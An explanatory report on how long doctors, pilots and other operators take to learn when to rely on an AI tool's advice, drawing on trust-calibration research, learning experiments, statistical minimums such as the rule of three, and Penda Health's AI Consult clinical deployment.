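# How long operators need to calibrate to an AI system, and whether deployment cadence allows it

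## What does it mean to be calibrated to an AI system?

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call a person *calibrated* when their use of a system fits what the system can do. A doctor with a new AI tool, for example, has to learn when to rely on its recommendations, because some will be wrong and ignoring them all would make the tool useless. People become calibrated through experience. This takes time, and the tool has to stay the same long enough for that experience to still apply.

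*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of calibration with Bonnie Muir's 1987 model of how people's trust in decision aids adjusts. In 1994, Lee and Moray defined calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities, while Bauhs and Cooke defined it as the relation between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Bauhs and Cooke's results show why the difference matters. Information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. A doctor's trust in a system affects patients only through what the doctor does, so it makes sense to define calibration by reliance, as the match between how far an operator relies on a system and how reliable it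 is, both overall and case by case.

### The terms, on a ward and in a cockpit

An *operator* is a person who uses a system's output at work and is responsible for the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives a hospital example. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. A doctor, the operator, decides whether to place that patient in a special and costly outpatient programme. For each patient, the classifier makes a recommendation, the doctor accepts or overrides it, and a result follows.

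*Outcome feedback* means learning afterwards whether the system was right, in this case by seeing whether the patient comes back. Bansal and colleagues describe a cycle in which feedback follows every decision and lets the operator learn when to trust the advice. On a real ward, though, if the doctor enrols a patient in the programme and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked.

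*Over-reliance* is accepting the system's output when it is wrong. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions later researchers still use, cites the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the output when it is right, as when a pilot dismisses a correct warning. The older literature calls over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse.

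The *error boundary* is the line between the kinds of case a system gets right and the kinds it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function f(x, h(x)), where x is the case and h(x) the system's output; f is true if the output is correct and false if it is not. Their hypothetical classifier fails on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. (The *decision* boundary is something else: it divides the patients whom the classifier expects back from those it does not.)

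An operator's *mental model* is their beliefs about what the system does and when it fails. In the same notation, it is m(x′), which is true for the cases the operator trusts the system to get right. A doctor who has noticed the system's failures among older patients, but not those among younger ones, has a half-correct mental model and will keep accepting bad advice about younger patients.

Here x′ stands for the features the operator can see, which may differ from those the system uses. A doctor may know that a patient does not take his tablets, which the records omit, while the classifier may use recent trends in test results that the doctor has not looked at. Two patients can then look the same to the doctor but different to the classifier, and the classifier's failures will seem random however long the doctor watches.

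Beliefs about a tool are usually less definite than true or false. Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, treat the person as holding several possible models of the system at once, each with its own weight:

P(success) = Σ P(success | M) × P(M), summed over every model M that the person thinks possible.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 70% chance that the classifier is right nine times in ten, and a 30% chance that it is right six times in ten. She therefore expects it to be right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. By Zahedi and colleagues' definition, her trust is appropriate if the classifier's real chance of being right is also 0.81. They assume that people update these probabilities as ideal Bayesian reasoners would, which overestimates how well people do this.

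### Right on average, wrong case by case

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill. For example, an operator can trust the automation and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

They then distinguish several ways trust can match or fail to match a system's capability. Calibration, in their narrower sense, concerns the level of trust. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if an operator trusts two tools almost equally when one is right 60% of the time and the other 95%. *Functional specificity* means that trust attaches to particular functions and modes, so a pilot might trust an autopilot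 to hold altitude but watch it closely on the approach. *Temporal specificity* means that trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, such as by dropping when weather degrades a sensor and recovering when the sky clears.

Lee later argued, in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023), that the focus on calibrating trust neglects the relational side of working with more capable automation. That may well be true of a system that acts as a teammate, but for a doctor who receives advice and signs off on the decision, matching reliance to reliability is still most of the problem.

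An operator can get the level right and everything else wrong. Imagine that the readmission classifier gives a yes-or-no answer for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. With only two possible answers, a doctor who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one, and the reverse. Three doctors use it:

| Doctor | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Final decisions right |
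|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |
| Indiscriminate | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

The selective and the indiscriminate doctor both accept 80% of the advice from a tool that is right 80% of the time. Judged by the average, both are perfectly calibrated. But the indiscriminate doctor can't tell which advice to accept, so she does exactly as well as someone who chooses at random. Her patients would be better off if the classifier decided alone, because it gets 80 of 100 cases right by itself and only 68 with her involved.

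The doctor who accepts every answer over-relies on all 20 wrong ones, yet still does better than the colleague who overrides indiscriminately. This makes it hard to judge reliance by a simple rule. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that total reliance may be beneficial where the automation is far better than the person. Overriding improves results only if the operator is sufficiently better than chance at telling which cases to override.

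### Comfort, trust, results and reliance

Researchers treat four different things as calibration: the operator feels comfortable with the system, the operator reports trusting it, the operator and system get better results together, or the operator accepts the system's right outputs and rejects its wrong ones. A pilot who says she has settled in to a new flight deck is describing the first. Only the fourth is calibration in the full sense. The terms a study uses do not help readers tell which of the four it measured. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts that researchers measure in largely the same way.

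In practice, how much people trust automation does not always match how much they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, put 17 active-duty military aviators through four trials of a simulated multitasking job, with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor the trust they reported after a trial predicted how much they used the automation. Using it more raised their scores by about one point for every 10% of extra use, but they did not feel that their workload was lighter. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a weak link between trust and use, but Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the wider literature and also found that, on average, people who trust automation more do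 not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

Reported trust and actual reliance also diverge after errors, when the gap does most harm. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) examined six studies and found that a drop in reported trust did not reliably bring a matching drop in reliance. In the one experiment among the six that deliberately introduced AI errors, participants reported less trust but kept over-relying on the AI. The sample is small, but it suggests that an operator who says "I've learnt to be careful with it" may not have changed their behaviour much.

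Good results don't show that an operator is calibrated either. The doctor in the table above reaches 80% by agreeing with the tool every time, and has learnt nothing about where it fails.

### What the measures catch and miss

The most direct measure counts how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that took roughly this approach. In 20 of them, participants decided alone, saw the advice, then decided again. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Some researchers look only at the four in which either the person or the AI starts out right and the other wrong, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out two ratios for these. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched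 to the AI's answer, out of those where the person began wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person began right and the AI was wrong. A doctor who switches in 9 of 12 cases of the first kind and keeps her answer in 2 of 8 of the second scores 0.75 and 0.25, which means that when she and the AI disagree, she usually follows it whether it is right or wrong.

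These ratios leave out every case in which the operator and the system agree from the start, including those where both are wrong for the same reason. They also require the operator's initial answer, and a working doctor often sees the system's recommendation before forming a view. Over-reliance can be observed only when the system is wrong. A tool that is right 95 times in 100 gives five such chances per hundred cases, so an estimate for a single operator stays rough for a long time. The ratios also don't show why people rely on a system. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) note in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* that people may rely on automation simply to reduce their workload.

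Cruder measures are common. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. Sixteen studies measured the accuracy of the final decision, which has the weakness already described.

Another approach is to ask people to predict whether the system is right. *Learning to Trust* (2026) fitted a model to such predictions and inferred that participants initially expected an AI displaying 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. Predictions reflect an operator's mental model more closely than counts of acceptances do. They can also distinguish an operator who overestimates the system's accuracy in general from one who can't tell which cases it gets right. But they don't show how operators behave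 under pressure, because a prediction has no consequences for the person making it, while overriding the system on a busy night shift takes several minutes and may cause an argument.

Questionnaires are the easiest tool to use, but the weakest. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants rated 15 AI predictions for their trust in each one, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so they measured more or less the same thing. Researchers also often adapt the standard scales, and *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering the components of a validated survey can easily undo the validation.

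Even a sound questionnaire can't show calibration unless its scores are compared with something else. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 studies of trust calibration and found that most researchers only checked whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Suppose people rate a 90% reliable tool at 85 out of 100 and a 60% reliable tool at 80. This check would count that as success because they ranked the tools correctly, even though they badly overtrust the less reliable one.

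The bigger problem for estimating how long calibration takes is who took part in the studies and for how long. None of those 96 studies took place in the field, and only two concerned medicine. Raees and Papangelis reviewed a newer set of 22 studies, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers, and they describe how reliance develops over time as under-explored.

### Cases, hours and months

*Calibration time* is the amount of experience an operator needs before their reliance on an AI system matches its reliability. It has to be stated in cases, hours and calendar months, because these can differ greatly for the same tool.

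An operator learns an AI system's error boundary by encountering its errors, so calibration depends first on how many cases the operator sees. If a type of error occurs once in 100 cases on average, the chance of never encountering it in n cases is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% only at about 300 cases. Over 300 cases, an operator will encounter the error three times on average, which may still be too few to show a pattern.

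Hours are the natural unit for continuous work such as flying, which has no obvious "case" to count, but they can overstate an operator's experience. A long-haul pilot who flies eight ten-hour sectors in a month logs 80 hours with the automation but monitors it during only eight approaches.

How many months calibration takes depends on the operator's workload and on how long outcomes take to arrive. A doctor who sees 15 suitable patients a day sees 300 in 20 working days, while one who sees three a week needs 100 weeks. With a readmission classifier, the doctor also waits up to 30 days to find out whether each prediction was right. If the developer replaced that classifier every six months, the busy doctor would have roughly four months left to use what she had learnt, and the other would have seen fewer than 80 patients.

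## How many uses does it take to learn where an AI system fails?

Even an operator who checked every output and forgot nothing would need a minimum number of cases to estimate a system's failure rate with much confidence. That minimum follows from probability alone, and real operators need more cases.

### The statistical minimum

Suppose a system errs with probability p on each case, independently of the other cases. The chance that n cases in a row contain no error is (1 − p)^n. A doctor who has checked n cases and found nothing wrong can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out is the one for which

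(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 100 cases with no errors, the error rate could still be 3%. To rule out a rate above 2%, the doctor needs 3/0.02 = 150 checked cases with no errors. If she finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and she needs about 237 cases.

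This covers only the average over all her patients. An error boundary is about kinds of case, and some kinds are uncommon. Take a group that makes up 5% of her patients. To see 150 of them she has to see 3,000 patients, which at 40 cases a day takes 75 working days. If she finds out what happened to only one patient in five, it takes 375 working days, or about a year and a half. These inputs are illustrative, but it is easy to substitute others:

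working days = 3 / (error rate to rule out × group's share of cases × share of outcomes learned × cases per day).

A doctor who sees 10 cases a day instead of 40 needs four times as many working days, or 1,500. She also needs to use the same version of the tool throughout, because an error-free record with one version doesn't establish an upper bound on the next version's error rate.

### Fifty trials in nine minutes

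People in experiments often learn far faster than this, partly because their task is easier. Distinguishing mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones takes much less evidence than distinguishing a 2% error rate from zero.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to each judge whether 50 of an AI's answers were right. For each answer, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and its stated confidence. They found out whether their judgement was correct immediately after making it. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could beat chance only by working out how the AI's stated confidence related to its accuracy.

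The AI was right half the time for everyone. Depending on the group, its reported confidence was well calibrated, too high, too low, or reversed, meaning the AI was right more often when it reported low confidence.

| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair guide | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
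| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern from the start could have scored 97%. The median participant took about nine minutes to finish the experiment. Participants with the overconfident AI judged 62% of its wrong answers to be right in the early trials and 19% in the late ones. At work, this mistake would be over-reliance.

The reversed signal was much harder. In that group, 44% of people failed to get above 60% correct over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

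Li and Steyvers explain these results with a learning rule in which people shift their beliefs in proportion to how surprised they are. Let c be the confidence that the AI displays and v the person's own estimate of the chance that it is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how much weight they give to the AI's confidence. After the trial, g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The surprise is g − v, and the person adjusts both quantities by a fraction of it:

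new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × ln(c / (1 − c))

The fractions α_b and α_w are learning rates. They differ from person to person and depend on whether the AI was right or wrong.

Suppose a newcomer starts with the average values, b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. The AI gives an answer with 80% confidence, she estimates an 83% chance that it is right, and it turns out to be wrong. Among people who mastered the reversed signal, α_w after an AI error averaged 0.50, which would cut her w to 0.12 in one trial. Among those who did not, it averaged 0.015, which would cut her w only to 0.67, and she would need more than 40 such errors to stop treating high confidence as a good sign. Because people differ this much, a single figure for calibration time can mislead even when everyone uses the same tool.

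The conditions for learning were very good. Participants saw the correct answer right after every trial, and because the AI was wrong half the time, each of them saw about 25 errors. A tool that fails once in 50 cases would take 1,250 cases to produce as many. Participants also had only one clue to learn, which the screen showed as a number. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all. But in one respect the experiment was harder than real work, because participants couldn't judge the answer for themselves, as a radiologist can by looking at the scan.

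### What people remember of a system's record

The rule of three gives every case equal weight, but people mostly don't. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* compares several models of learning, using data from 240 students who classified ships with automated advice. After each ship, the students found out whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next advice would be right.

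The model that fitted best overall uses the *delta rule*, a simpler relative of the rule above:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 for right advice and 0 for wrong. In the best-fitting version, people keep two such estimates, one slow and one fast. They normally go by the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ so much that the system seems to have changed. The slow learning rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the condition, and the fast one between 0.11 and 0.44.

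These rates limit how much evidence a person can hold in mind. Under the delta rule, each new case shrinks the weight of all earlier ones by a factor of 1 − α, and the estimate ends up about as steady as a plain average of (2 − α)/α cases. For α = 0.03 that is 66 cases. For a fast rate of 0.38 it is about four. A doctor who learned at the slow rate of 0.03 would never have more than 66 cases' worth of evidence in her head, however many years she used the tool, and the rule of three asks for 150. (A written tally of errors would not fade like this.)

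The students may have had good reason to forget older cases and favour recent ones, because the system's reliability changed partway through most of these experiments. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, a model that gives all past cases equal weight best described at most 9% in any condition. In a condition where reliability dipped from 90% to 70% and then recovered, 47% were best described as not having learned at all.

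People also give errors more weight than successes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes this as one of the two main findings of earlier research on how trust changes. This weighting may help explain why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes that underestimation to an expectation that machines will be flawless.

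Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how long the effect of a few bad errors lasts. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. They judged each answer right or wrong, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could look up the answers. For one group, the system was confidently wrong on questions 11 to 15, but its confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy on the other 55.

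Those five errors had a lasting effect. The group that saw them bet about 5 cents a question and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who didn't see them. After the errors, the group earned about 4.0 cents a question instead of 5.2. Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets less, but cut earnings almost as much, to 4.2 cents.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. After one error, bets dropped by half a cent, which could have been chance. After nine, people judged only 72% of answers correctly up to question 40, and 84% after that. Their bets rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, and stayed a cent below those of people who had seen no such errors. Their judgment therefore recovered sooner than their willingness to bet.

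It is hard to fault people for this caution when they have just seen a system be confidently wrong several times in a row, because they cannot know that the fault has gone. Even if the next 45 answers contained no confident errors, the rule of three would still allow a rate of confident errors of up to 3/45, or about 7%.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another, which is more worrying for case-by-case calibration. In another version of the experiment, the system answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. People did distinguish between the subjects, but more than half of the effect carried over to the one without confident errors.

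### Why some error boundaries are easier to learn

How fast an operator learns also depends on the pattern of the AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game in which online workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button instead gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers had decided at random which objects counted as defective, so workers could learn when Marvin failed but not how to spot defects themselves.

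One worker's record shows how this happens. Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. After an early loss, the worker stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She eventually learned to override Marvin on those too, then made another mistake on a red one. She then worked out that colour was irrelevant and made no more mistakes. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

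That case was easy, with three visible features and a single rule. Workers scored lower when Marvin's errors followed a two-part rule, such as "red squares, or small circles", and generally when the objects had more features, because both changes increase the number of possible rules. If each feature has two values, three features allow 12 rules of the "small circle" kind and 66 pairs of such rules, while ten features allow 180 rules and 16,110 pairs. A patient's record has far more than ten features, but a doctor's medical knowledge rules out most of the combinations. Training that shows the doctor the AI system's typical failures in advance could rule out more.

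Randomness also made learning harder. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on objects that didn't, the share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100% over time. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, the share stayed close to 50%.

The payments may explain part of this failure. When Marvin was wrong about 15% of ordinary objects, accepting its advice on them gained a worker only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents if it had always been right. Workers who had lost 16 cents a few times had little reason to go back to accepting Marvin's advice. But the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, so the published results probably make learning look somewhat easier than it was. In practice, most AI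 systems resemble the hardest version of Marvin, in that they fail often on some kinds of case and occasionally on the rest.

### Language models

Language models' errors are particularly irregular. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the models as highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, and says users can't easily tell which is which. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. How much people gain from such a system depends on both its average performance and whether they can find the areas where it is reliable.

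If users could learn nothing about one kind of task from a model's success at another, the rule of three would apply to each kind separately. An analyst who used a language model for 20 kinds of task would need to check 20 × 150 = 3,000 answers to rule out a 2% error rate in all of them. People instead generalise from a few answers, which is much quicker but works only if the model's abilities are related in the way they expect.

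Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people seeing a model get one question right or wrong and then revising their expectations about another. People generalised in consistent, predictable ways, but the models' abilities often didn't follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but they could have the same problem, because impressive answers encourage people to trust a model with more kinds of question, including some on which it is weak.

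Experience corrects these expectations only partly. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, still did after seeing evidence that they weren't, and never formed a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that repeated use can't fully eliminate people's misjudgements of AI. That seems too strong as a general rule, given how well most people learned in Li and Steyvers's experiment, but it is plausible for a system whose failures have no pattern a user can see.

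A more recent experiment suggests that people respond more to how many errors a system makes than to where it makes them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI to generate diagrams. The AI failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. As expected, people used it less when they saw more errors. But errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps participants understood that what is easy for a person may not be easy for an AI, or perhaps they were just keeping a rough count of failures. An operator who learns only the count will rely on the system the right amount overall but won't know which answers to check.

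Many experiments are also too short to show where people's beliefs settle. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel and questions about images, and who reported their beliefs after every outcome. These reports are unusually detailed, but each person had only ten trials per topic. If an AI gets one answer in 20 wrong, about 60% of people will see no errors in ten trials.

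### When nobody finds out whether the system was right

In all the experiments above where people learned well, they found out whether the AI had been right. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, participants completed 300 trials without being told whether they or an automated aid had been right. In each trial, the aid gave a recommendation and participants judged whether a picture made up of blue and orange squares was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the true ratio was 51 to 49.

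For 53 of the participants, the aid started no better than chance and improved by 10 percentage points every 50 trials until it was perfect. Their trust in it fell anyway, and didn't recover even in the last 50 trials, when it made no mistakes. Another 49 people began with an aid that was 70% reliable, and their trust rose over the first 200 trials before levelling off. But they still under-relied on it a good deal. They got only 80% to 85% of answers right, even though the aid was perfect for the last 150 trials and they could have got everything right by agreeing with it.

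The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, which ran the study, has suggested that people who start with a bad aid soon learn to ignore it and then don't notice when it gets better. This can't be the full explanation, because their accuracy rose as the aid improved, which wouldn't have happened if they had been ignoring it completely.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports a follow-up experiment that measured reliance directly. Participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation and then answered again. Among the 80 people in the analysis, reported trust stayed flat whether the aid was getting better or worse. But over time, people with an improving aid tended to switch to its answer more often, and people with a worsening aid less often. Neither trend was statistically significant alone,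 though the difference between them was. People seem to have picked up something about the aid's reliability even though the trust they reported didn't change.

They could have learned it from how often the aid agreed with them. If a person is right with probability q and the aid with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

Someone who is right 75% of the time agrees with a useless aid 50% of the time and with a perfect aid 75% of the time, while someone who is only guessing agrees with any aid 50% of the time. Agreement is therefore a weak substitute for outcome feedback, especially for the people who most need help.

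Estimating an aid's reliability from how often it agrees with you is also slow. Suppose someone who is right 75% of the time is judging an aid that is right 90% of the time. They agree on 70% of cases, and the variance of her estimate per case is 0.7 × 0.3 / (2 × 0.75 − 1)² = 0.84. If she learned whether the aid was right each time, the variance would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Without that feedback, she needs about nine times as many cases to get an equally good estimate, even if she knows her own accuracy. If she and the aid tend to make the same mistakes, she will also overestimate the aid's reliability.

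People's beliefs about a system's accuracy can even become less correct as they use it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed and corrected the output of systems whose accuracy never changed. Those who worked with a system that found objects in images came to think it was getting less accurate, while those who worked with one that sorted texts by topic came to think it was getting more accurate.

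### Why learning takes longer at work

The most obvious difference between these experiments and real work is how often the system fails. The table below shows how many errors a participant could expect to see, and how many cases an operator would need to handle to see that many errors from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time.

| Experiment | Cases per person | Expected errors | Outcome feedback | Cases needed at a 2% error rate |
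|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Trust* | 50 | 25 | After every case | 1,250 |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues, group without the bad run | 60 | 18 | After every case | 900 |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, aid improving from 50% | 300 | 75 | None | 3,750 |

At 40 cases a day, 1,250 cases take a little over six weeks if the operator learns every outcome, and about 31 weeks if she learns one in five. This conversion is rough because people may learn more from a rare error that stands out than from one of many, or they may dismiss it as a fluke.

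Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, show how well people can detect a drop in an aid's reliability when monitoring is part of their job. Sixty people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid that was initially either 75% or 90% reliable. They got used to it over about 60 cases, then worked through 100 more and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. After 40 of those cases, there was an even chance that a person had pressed the button if reliability had fallen by about 10 percentage points. After all 100, the drop needed for an even chance was 4.6 points for the aid that began at 90% and 2.5 points for the one that began at 75%.

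The 2.5 figure is less impressive than it looks, because the fitted curves imply that about 31% of people with the less reliable aid would have pressed the button even if nothing had changed, compared with about 9% with the more reliable one. But 4.6 points is impressive. The number of errors a 90% reliable aid makes in 100 cases typically varies by about three through chance alone, so someone keeping a careful tally could hardly have done much better.

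Operators don't usually check every output and watch for changes at the same time, though, and they have less reason to do so as a tool proves reliable. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that high reliability can lead people to relax their monitoring. Checking less slows learning just when errors are hardest to find. Suppose a doctor checks every case until she has seen 50 without an error, then every second case until she has checked another 50, then every fourth. She needs 350 cases (50 + 100 + 200) to reach 150 checks. If she does this with a patient group that makes up 5% of her cases, she needs to see 7,000 patients. That takes 175 working days, compared with 75 if she checks every case in the group, even if she can find out the right answer whenever she checks.

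The rule of three works only if the cases an operator checks are a fair sample. A doctor who rechecks only the recommendations that seem odd will catch odd-looking errors but learn nothing about plausible ones, and a long run without finding a mistake may make her more confident in the plausible recommendations she hasn't checked. An operator who distrusts the system and stops reading its advice also can't see if it has improved.

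Late feedback adds a further delay. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, a doctor who sees 40 patients each working day will have seen about 840 before she learns the first result. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, it will have given her about 17 wrong recommendations by then.

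## How long do clinicians take to learn an AI tool?

A clinician who follows an AI tool's advice may wait months to learn whether it was right, and often never finds out, whereas a pilot can usually see within minutes whether an autopilot has done what it should. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, is one of the few places to observe how clinicians learn under these conditions. It has given its staff two versions of an AI adviser since 2024, and researchers have published four studies of how staff used the tool.

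### Why outcomes teach clinicians slowly

Serious disease is rare in screening, so a tool's worst errors are rarer still. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer and an AI tool misses one cancer in ten. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day will come across a missed cancer once every 40 working days on average, or about three times in six months. At the time, each miss will look to her like any other all-clear.

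Radiologists also get some of their feedback late. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool only on cases with at least two years of follow-up. By that standard, a radiologist would still be finding out in 2028 which of her 2026 all-clears were wrong. False alarms come to light sooner, because a woman called back for more tests usually gets an answer within weeks. The radiologist therefore sees the tool's false alarms before the cancers it missed, and she may learn to discount its warnings while still trusting its all-clears.

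In primary care, clinicians may never learn a patient's outcome. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit to Vyonne Njeri, one of the clinical officers who see most of Penda's patients. Clinical officers train for three years, do a year's internship and then work without a doctor present. Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Penda's tool, AI Consult, prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri learned the tool was right because she had referred him. Without the prompt, she said, he would have gone home, and she would have had no way of knowing the tool had missed something.

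The feedback clinicians do get can mislead them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and got answers from fewer than 40%. Patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to have sought care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% vs. 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. A clinician who judged treatment by patient satisfaction would have drawn the wrong conclusion about these prescriptions.

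The clinician who used the tool may also not be the person who learns the outcome. In the same study, 1,166 patients saw both a clinician who had the tool and one who didn't, mostly because a shift ended partway through the visit. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a later randomised trial at Penda in which research assistants, rather than clinicians, phoned the patients on days 3 and 14.

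Bad outcomes were also rare. About 2% of patients in the trial, or about two per clinician, had a treatment failure, such as unresolved symptoms or an unplanned trip to hospital. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A clinician who saw 40 patients a day would take 14 years to see that many, so clinicians have to judge the tool mostly by whether its advice looks right, with some help from test results and colleagues.

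### Eight months with a button

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians pressed a button in the patient's electronic record, and a language model commented on what they had written. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers 258,106 visits over the next eight months. Clinicians used the tool in 4% of visits at the start and 47% at the end. Use grew slowly at first, from 1,871 visits in February to 5,156 in May, then much faster, reaching 20,085 in September.

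Penda barely changed the tool in that time, apart from adding an option in September to check the quality of a clinician's notes. So the growth came from the clinicians, and from the training sessions and peer support Penda used to encourage them.

But clinicians can take up a tool without learning when to rely on it. They rated 31% of the tool's answers and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up, so we can learn almost nothing from the ratings about which advice they thought was wrong. In interviews, staff said their confidence in the tool had grown. The logs didn't record which clinician saw each patient, so it isn't clear whether individuals used the tool more over time or more clinicians started using it.

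Clinicians whose AI tool had been available for five to eight months appeared to do worse than if they had accepted its advice at random. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by Kenyan doctors of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The reviewers found harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians had followed it at least partly in 67 of them (58%). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

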